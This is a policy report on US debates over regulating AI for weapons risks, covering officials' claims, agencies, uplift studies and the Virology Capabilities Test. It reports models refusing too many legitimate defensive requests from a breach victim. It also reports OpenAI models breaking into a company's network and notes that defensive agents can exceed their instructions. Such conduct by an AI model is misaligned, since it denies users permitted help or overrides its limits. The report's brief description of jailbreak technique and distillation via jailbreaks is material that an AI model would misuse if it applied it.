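# AI-enabled weapons and national security risks as US officials' reasons for regulating AI

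## The weapons in question, the officials and the policy so far

Since 2023, officials in the United States have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help people or states build and use new weapons, and that this danger justifies regulating the companies that develop it. President Joe Biden acted on the argument in an executive order of October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and for more than a year his officials treated regulation as the threat, because it might end the country's lead over China. In the spring of 2026 the administration began to take up parts of the argument it had dismissed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*,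 also considers Mythos important, but adds a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

The products at issue are general-purpose AI models, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines as models that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A single model can draft letters, repair code and answer questions about chemistry. This makes regulation difficult, because a rule against weapons-making applies to a product that most people use for something else.

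### Three separate dangers

Officials often list the dangers together. In November 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced a group of agencies that would jointly test AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and "conventional military capabilities". A July 2026 House bill, which the Office of Rep. Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons in one clause of its definition of catastrophic risk.

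Such lists save drafters space but make the argument harder to weigh, because the dangers differ in who would do the harm, how much of the work AI could take over, and what a rule could do about it. For example, evidence of a real cyberattack doesn't show whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

One worry is that an AI model could advise someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might explain a scientific point that a would-be attacker has misunderstood, or suggest why a laboratory procedure failed. The attacker would still have to obtain the materials and equipment and do the work by hand. How much danger the advice adds in practice is uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a scientific review by more than 100 experts. Much of the debate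 is about novices and small groups, because a lack of knowledge may be holding them back, whereas states with weapons programmes already employ scientists. Despite the uncertainty, some developers put heightened safeguards on their models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices with biological weapons, according to the review's official release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

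A model can do much more of the work itself in a cyberattack. Most of the work involves software: finding a flaw in the target's code, writing a program that exploits it, and running commands that copy or destroy data. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text, can attempt each of these steps, or a human attacker can use a model to help with some of them. The attacker doesn't need a laboratory, and investigators have real cases to study. Defenders can also use a model to find flaws in their own code, and may repair them before an attacker exploits them. This is one reason that restricting access to a strong model is an incomplete answer. Klare gives another, which is that AI experts soon concluded that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would shortly have abilities like those of Mythos.

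The remaining danger comes from AI that armed forces build into weapons and into their own decisions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, as when a drone picks out and strikes vehicles after its operator has lost radio contact. Other military systems sift intelligence or propose targets and leave the decision to an officer. In all of these the user is a government, often the American one, and a company, rather than the government, can be the one seeking limits. Klare recounts that in February 2026, during contract negotiations, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred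 the company from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court. Filters that refuse dangerous questions, a common remedy for the CBRN worry, would not settle a dispute over how the government may use AI.

The categories overlap somewhat. For example, a military unit's use of a commercial model to break into an enemy's networks is both a cyberattack and a military use. But most of the evidence that officials cite concerns only one danger, and identifying which one is useful.

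### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available, as Claude Mythos did when Anthropic announced it. A model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. Legislators tend to want a fixed threshold, and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act sets one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, or calculations, used to train the model.

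The narrower term "covered frontier model" refers to a model that the National Security Agency designates for its cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. A model could lead the world in biology and still not receive the designation if it were poor at hacking.

Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with the other tools they already have. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students complete a difficult laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and that 30 out of 100 similar students complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 10 students in 100, because 20 would have completed it without the model. Showing that a model can answer a hard question about a weapon does not by itself measure uplift, since the answer may be in a library.

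Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. They include refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do during testing, developers frequently give government evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

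A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model refuses to answer a user's question about a poison, so the user asks for a scene in a play where a chemist explains the recipe, and the model writes it. A successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the help was accurate or more than a search engine offers.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that the Chinese company Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, and that US government testers assessed it. People who download a model can run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot see their requests, and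 can retrain it to stop refusing them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace with open-weight models. The developer also cannot recall copies that others already have, so a government order to withdraw a model works far better on a closed one.

### Who does what in Washington

No single agency regulates AI in the United States, and responsibility for weapons risk is spread over at least eight bodies.

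The White House sets policy through executive orders. These direct federal agencies, can bind others only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it, and last only until a president revokes them. The two presidential advisers who matter most for day-to-day policy are Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their influence over AI testing has grown. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited both to help manage the government's main civilian testing body, and in October the administration was planning to move three of that body's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information.

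That testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though some of the centre's own headlines still use CAISI. The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

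CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its NIST page. It also evaluates foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and works to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Commerce also has binding export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it provides a technology to foreign persons or countries.

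The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of cyber skill. The NSA is well suited to judging cyber dangers because it has deep experience of both attack and defence, but outsiders will find a classified threshold hard to check.

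The Department of Homeland Security works mainly on defence, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can issue binding directives on computer security to civilian federal agencies, and it helps state and local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure. Trump's June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are unlikely to have large security staffs. The order also puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

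The Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, handle nuclear questions. Information about weapons is often classified, as Security Management points out. An AI company therefore cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about warhead design is accurate enough to be dangerous, but the department's scientists can. The department and ten of its national laboratories were founding members of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a testing group that NIST announced in November 2024. The Pentagon, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health were also founding members. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

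The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, deals with AI mainly as a customer. It wants the best models quickly and on its own terms, and a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 supports both aims. Klare quotes its instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing of the systems that national security agencies adopt, and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

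The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, which assess what foreign states and terrorist groups are doing with AI. The current director, Jay Clayton, also heads the president's AI task force.

Only Congress can give any of these bodies lasting power to require tests or stop a release. It has legislated more readily on the government's own use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the 2026 defence act has provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems. For private developers, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, presents the choice still to be decided as between the current voluntary approach and federal requirements to test certain models before release.

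### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among much else required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government.

- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of the new term.

- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which described a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI and called for the removal of regulatory barriers.

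- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and at first both the company and the administration sought to restrict access to it.

- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to covered frontier models and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

- June 12, 2026: The administration issued an export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline.

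- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

- October 4, 2026: Trump named Clayton to lead a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

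- December 4, 2026: Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and all three, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would give the government power to block dangerous models.

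## The argument that new weapons justify regulation

Officials rarely set out the whole argument in one place. They assert parts of it in letters, hearings and interviews, and anyone who wants to weigh it has to put the parts together. In its fullest form it runs:

1. AI lowers the skill that a person needs to do great harm.
2. The harm would be large and hard to reverse.
3. The companies that develop AI would not bear its full cost.
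4. Only the government holds the secret knowledge that a judgement of the danger requires.
5. Therefore the government must test the most capable models, or restrict them.

A large danger alone would not justify regulation, because the companies might deal with it themselves. The claims about cost and secret knowledge are meant to explain why they won't or can't. Many officials assert the danger without making those claims, and several who accept most of the argument ask for something other than regulation.

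### What officials have claimed

The claim about skill is older than Mythos. Biden's executive order of October 2023 included among its examples of dangerous models one that would make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. A year later, Biden's national security adviser opened a speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), with General Eisenhower's plan for a war college that would "develop doctrine" instead of following it.

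Republicans now also argue that AI could reduce the skill needed to build a weapon. At a House hearing on June 4, 2026, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that models without the right safeguards could help a bad actor work through "the hardest steps of building a biological weapon", according to the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He also called a model that searches for software flaws a defensive advantage in the right hands and "a weapon" in the wrong ones.

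Three weeks earlier, 35 House members of both parties had written to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They cited Anthropic's report that its model Mythos could help non-experts find serious software flaws. For CBRN research they gave a forecast instead, warning that general-purpose models "may acquire" new capabilities before federal agencies have time to adjust.

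Five Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff of California, were similarly careful in a letter on August 3. They wrote that frontier models "may also lower barriers for malicious cyber activity" and that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On October 13 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote that AI systems were becoming "dramatically more capable" at finding software flaws and operating autonomously, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. This is a claim about what models can do, and a model can become more useful to experts without helping beginners much. That distinction matters less as agents do more of the work themselves.

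Officials mostly describe the size of the harm by naming possible targets. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, warned on September 24 that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told ABC that a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" was being prepared, according to a Korean news report, *'재앙적 AI 위험'...美 의회 "규제법 준비" vs 국방부 "과도한 조치* (정, 2026). The same report says Kelly also said that Washington had to take the issue seriously. The alarm that month came from current and former Anthropic staff who warned that AI might wipe out humanity, so "catastrophic" covered much more than weapons.

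None of these statements explains why the harm would be hard to reverse. How hard it would be depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release. After a cyberattack, a hospital can restore its computers from backups, although patients may die during the outage. The premise is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.

The claim that developers don't bear the full cost describes what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer collects fees from millions of users, but if one of them uses its product to start an epidemic, the victims bear nearly all the loss. A court could make the company pay, but only up to what the company is worth. Meanwhile, a developer that takes precautions may lose customers to a rival that skips them.

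Officials come close to stating this reasoning. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Cantwell telling the Senate on September 15 that colleagues should "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants". That week Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Lawyers call such an obligation a duty of care. It is a standard legal remedy for an externality because it makes a company responsible for harm to strangers.

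The premise is easy to overstate, because companies also lose customers, staff and reputation when their products do harm, and some act on that without a legal order. Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic at first gave it to roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix their own flaws. That doesn't show that every developer would do the same, or that Anthropic would do it again with a competitor close behind.

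The claim about secret knowledge is strongest for classified subjects such as warhead design. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made a broader version of it in a May 14 letter to cabinet members and White House advisers. Banks (2026) wrote that Mythos had made it more urgent for the United States to lead the world in evaluating the national security implications of advanced AI. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) points out in a letter that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director also decides when it is appropriate to share the government's assessments with AI developers and researchers.

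But "only the government" is too strong. Budd's letter also describes a healthy and competitive field of AI researchers and benchmarking organizations outside government. Cantwell and Rounds want qualified third parties to test models alongside federal laboratories. In cybersecurity especially, much of the expertise sits in companies, and Anthropic told the government what Mythos could do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects to secrecy itself, and told a Washington audience in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". It is still true that the government knows some things that outside evaluators can't, which supports giving it a role in testing but not a monopoly.

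Some officials conclude that new weapons justify regulation. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Hawley told reporters in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that the bill would "firm it up". Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Senators agreed on the danger but not on a text, and their bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

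### How much harm AI would add

Whether the danger is large enough to justify a rule depends on quantities that these officials leave out. A simple way to arrange them is:

added harm = number of people who try × (chance of success with AI − chance without AI) × damage per success

The difference in the brackets is the uplift from AI, measured for a complete attack. A rule about AI would not stop attackers who would succeed without AI.

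Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to carry out a mass killing, that each has a 0.0003 chance of success with AI and a 0.0001 chance without it, and that each success kills 10,000 people. AI raises each person's chance by 0.0002, which adds 2,000 expected deaths (1,000 × 0.0002 × 10,000).

The 2,000 deaths are an average over many imagined repetitions, and the actual toll would never be 2,000. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, AI raises the chance of at least one successful attack from about 10% to about 26%. With or without AI, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, and the next most likely is that 10,000 people die. A government that waited for casualties before acting could therefore wait for years while the expected harm was high. This also makes the argument hard to refute, because both an alarmed official and a sceptic might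 expect a decade without a successful attack.

The answer moves a great deal with the inputs. Each row below changes one number in the invented case and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the invented case | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 2,000 |
| 100 people try, instead of 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance with AI is 0.0011 | 10,000 |
| Chance with AI is 0.0002 | 1,000 |
| Chance without AI is already 0.0003 | 0 |
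| Each success kills 100 people | 20 |
| Each success kills 1 million people | 200,000 |

If the estimate of the number of attackers or of the damage is ten times too high, the answer is also ten times too high. An error in either of the two chances can change the answer by a larger factor, because the answer depends on the small difference between them. If the chance without AI were 0.00025, the added deaths would fall from 2,000 to 500, even though attackers with AI would be just as dangerous as before.

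The formula also assumes that the same number of people try with or without AI. With AI, people who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless might try it. If 500 more people joined the original 1,000, each with the same 0.0003 chance, they would add another 1,500 expected deaths, for a total of 3,500.

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a mass killing with a biological weapon if they thought they could. Researchers can measure how well volunteers do parts of the work with and without a model, but no ethical experiment can measure the chance of completing an attack. Estimates of damage have to come from past epidemics and simulations, and they range over several orders of magnitude. The record is better for cyberattacks, because attempts are frequent and victims report some of them, but officials still tend to cite exposure instead of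 damage. In a November letter to Clayton, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, Cantwell and Rounds repeated CNN's report that a vulnerability in PHP, a common web programming language, could affect up to 70% of websites. That figure is the share of sites that had the flaw, not the share that an attacker would have damaged.

Because so much is unknown, a large enough estimate of damage can make almost any rule look worthwhile. The formula is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who both dread a pandemic may differ only over the chance of success without AI, and an experiment could narrow that difference. The formula can also be used to judge a proposed rule by how much of the added harm it would remove.

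### Objections and replies

A sceptic can object that the information is already public. Scientists have described dangerous pathogens in journals for decades, and lists of common software flaws are free to read. If that is enough for an attacker, the chance of success without AI in the formula is almost as high as the chance with it.

The reply is that having access to a fact in a library is different from knowing which fact solves a problem. Evidence from cybersecurity supports this. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the June hearing that attackers generally exploit the same kinds of flaws that experts have known about for decades, and that even Mythos finds buffer overflows, a type of flaw that dates from 1972. He said AI changes the speed and scale at which people find and exploit them. A model can therefore make an attacker more effective even when the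 knowledge is entirely public. The same may not be true of biology, where fewer steps happen on a screen. The experiments on novices address that question directly, and without them neither side can claim to be right about biology.

Another objection is that even if a model can supply the missing knowledge, knowledge is not the main barrier. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment, and manual skill that people develop through months of failed attempts in the lab. Even with a perfect written protocol, most beginners would get stuck. If that is right, the chance of success is tiny with or without AI.

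Pointing out that an attacker's chance of success is tiny doesn't fully answer the argument, because tiny chances can still add up to serious harm. In the invented example, 9,997 of every 10,000 attackers fail even with a model, and the added harm still comes to 2,000 expected deaths. The objection is also weaker for people who have laboratory training and lack one specialized piece of knowledge, and it barely applies to cyberattacks, which need only a computer and a connection. But it does affect the choice of remedy. If materials are the bottleneck, the government can guard them. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. This check, called synthesis screening, works whether the customer got advice from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

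AI also helps defenders, as all three industry witnesses at the June hearing said, and a full account of the harm it causes would subtract the harm it prevents. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded, told members that an agent that finds unknown flaws protects people "in the hands of a defender" and exposes them in the hands of an attacker. Cable said that rewriting old code to make it secure, which once took years and cost millions of dollars, could now take weeks and cost thousands. Both witnesses represent firms with something to sell, but a tool that finds flaws is probably useful to both attackers and defenders.

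An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Cable reported that owners had fixed only 6%, or about 90, of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed with Mythos. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, expected AI to make software safer eventually but thought that adversaries might have the advantage in the short term. Cantwell and Rounds estimated that testing and installing patches across connected systems takes weeks or months. Small water utilities and local governments, which Meserole singled out, are likely to be slowest. This delay is a decent argument for giving defenders a head start, but a weaker one for permanent limits, which can also hinder defenders. The five senators noted in August that when OpenAI models broke into another company's network in July, the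 victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too many of its requests.

The defenders' advantage is less clear in biology. Hospitals cannot get a new vaccine overnight, because someone has to develop, test and manufacture it first. The claim that defence will catch up is therefore a stronger argument against regulating cyber capabilities than against regulating biological ones.

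Foreign open-weight models trouble supporters of regulation as much as opponents. Ogles told the June hearing that Chinese laboratories were releasing such models, which run at a fraction of the cost of American ones. A US rule cannot make such a model refuse a request. If an attacker can get the same help from a foreign model, restricting an American one does not lower the attacker's chance of success, and it burdens honest users. The five senators added that rules can make the problem worse, because customers who can't predict when the US government will cut off an American model have a reason to build on a Chinese one.

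One reply relies on the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. Ogles described Chinese models as good enough for most of what an ordinary business needs, but finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software requires a more capable model. While the gap lasts, limiting the leading American models gives defenders time, though the five senators wrote that Chinese models were rapidly closing it. The extra time helps most when a patch can remove the danger, and less against biological weapons, because dangerous advice may still be useful to an attacker once an open model can give it.

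The other reply is that American models help to produce the foreign ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger model, and Meserole testified that this transfers advanced capabilities without the safeguards. The 35 House members cited an April 2026 White House memorandum, which warned that entities mainly based in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale, using proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Checks on who is using American models could slow this down, but a safety test before release would not unless it also covered account security. The objection doesn't make US rules useless, but it does mean that their benefit shrinks over time and depends heavily on which rule Congress picks.

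### Emil Michael's dismissal

Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post that drew more than 150 million views. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, bluntly rejected the alarm. On September 10 he told a defence conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, quotes him as saying, "It just goes to fear of data centers, fear of change". Michael thought the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

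Michael's speech answered a warning about extinction and lost jobs, and it isn't a denial that AI can help people make weapons. He had raised that worry himself in June, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Michael told a Washington Post event that Mythos and models like it belonged to a category of "cyber weapons", and that companies had a responsibility to be careful about their "weaponization potential". He proposed that companies with such models let the government examine their systems for 30 days to find weak points in places such as electricity grids and public hospitals. He said the companies had all agreed, and he credited "even Anthropic".

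The two positions are compatible. Michael accepts that some models are dangerous but rejects compulsion as the remedy. His appeal to the market is his weakest reason, because a market disciplines a company mainly through its customers, and the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may not be customers. His other reasons are better supported. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a channel through which its six member companies share information about threats, and a 30-day government examination would address the companies' lack of secret knowledge. Both still depend on every important developer agreeing to take part, even when a delay would cost it money.

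Michael also has a stake in the outcome. He leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster and helped lead the failed negotiations with Anthropic. At the September conference, he repeated that the military needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who has no such dispute with a supplier, reached a similar conclusion five days later. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said of the companies, and he worried that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

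Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took a middle position that same day. He rejected the idea that the danger was a hoax. He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law, with consequences for companies that did not follow them.

### Remedies other than regulation

Officials who assert the danger often go on to ask for better defence, as Cantwell and Rounds did in November. They told Clayton that AI was finding flaws faster than many organizations could respond, and they asked for a national "grand challenge" in which government, industry and the national laboratories would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. NIST would measure how fast and how reliable the fixes were, and CISA would help get the tools to banks, hospitals and small businesses. The senators also wanted NIST to write security standards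 for the defensive agents, which can exceed their instructions or introduce dangerous code. A month earlier, their main requests had included federal testing of models for serious national security risks. Their account of the threat supports either programme but doesn't by itself settle how much of each the country needs.

The 35 House members asked mainly for coordination. They wanted a plan for handling the many reports of software flaws that AI would produce, early access to strong models for trusted defenders under a voluntary framework, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in capability, including in CBRN assistance. They raised the possibility of compulsion only once, for software owners rather than AI developers, when they asked whether the government had enough legal authority for cases where "involuntary patching may be necessary".

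Young's September letter is more modest still. It asked the National Security Council to hold recurring discussions with federal officials, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, according to the opening of the senator's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Young and Kelly have also introduced a bill that would direct the NSA to write a security playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to his office's release, *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. If the worry is that a hostile state will steal a model and use it as a weapon, better security addresses that more directly than testing what the model can do.

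To justify regulation, supporters of the weapons argument need to show that defence, biosecurity and voluntary cooperation would leave too much of the added harm in place. This is easiest to argue for threats such as biological weapons, where defences are slow and one careless developer can undo the caution of the rest, and harder where a software patch would be enough.

The five senators who wrote in August had another reason for wanting a law, which doesn't depend on the size of the danger. In June, the administration had been worried enough about a model to cut off access to it through export controls, with little public explanation. The senators argued that because the government will intervene anyway, developers and customers need a statute so they can know the rules beforehand. Among other things, they asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable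 flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

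## Experiments on AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Experiments can help estimate one part of the expected-harm formula, the uplift from AI, although researchers have to measure it on safer tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Models now help novices a great deal on written tasks. In the only large laboratory trial, in the summer of 2025, they helped little, if at all. Models have improved a lot since then, and researchers have not repeated the trial with current ones.

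### How an uplift experiment works

Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. Both get the same task, the same amount of time and ordinary internet access, and one also gets an AI model. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a large difference in scores is probably due to the model. Without the internet-only group, researchers could not measure uplift, which is how much the model improves on what people can do with the internet alone.

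Small samples are a constant problem. Suppose 3 of 20 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 20, twice as many, succeed with a model. Even if the model had no effect, luck would put the AI group at least that far ahead more than one time in five. When researchers report "no statistically significant difference", they mean they can't rule out luck, which is weaker than showing that the model didn't help.

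The choice of model version and task also matters. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could get after a successful jailbreak, while testing the public version shows what an ordinary user gets. Most studies use written tasks, which are cheap and quick to grade. Laboratory work takes months, and researchers have to substitute harmless materials for dangerous ones.

### Planning studies in 2024 and 2025

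In the first public studies, people wrote plans or answered questions about them. In January 2024 the research organization RAND reported on a study in which small teams played the role of attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts who judged the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered some participants.

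The same month, OpenAI published a larger study, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Both studies used models from 2023. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported a different result with newer models, using a design similar to RAND's. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.) Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to people with Claude 4 models and found substantially fewer critical failures in their plans.

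Anthropic had already put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. It called this a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that, in June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology, and that the company worried about "novice uplift".

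Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the developers' tests, wasn't convinced that they provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. It attributed this largely to the tests' limitations, and still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. That seems right, because a company can have good reason to add a filter before it is proven necessary, particularly if the filter is inexpensive and the possible harm is a pandemic. A legislator would need stronger evidence to justify banning a model.

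### The Virology Capabilities Test

Other researchers tested the models directly, without a human user. In the spring of 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment or how to make one work, and its designers wanted to test knowledge that virologists usually pick up in the laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and that it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

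Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true one. Even on the shortest questions, a random guess would be right only one time in 16. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, noted in its lessons from later laboratory work.

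Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the test, was initially shocked. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports his later suggestion that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. This explanation is plausible for troubleshooting but doesn't cover the manual part of the work.

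Scores have since risen and then levelled off. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, and the earlier Mythos models scored between 56% and 59%. All of these models beat the experts, but because their scores are so close, the test no longer shows much about whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

A high score also doesn't show how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13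 hours for the most involved tasks.

Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The largest gain the researchers describe on any single test was about fourfold, so 4.16 is probably an estimate from a statistical model rather than a ratio of average scores. Novices with AI beat experts with the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

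The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models, perhaps because they couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. The uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same. A weakness of the study is that ten people did most of the written work, and all of them knew when they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

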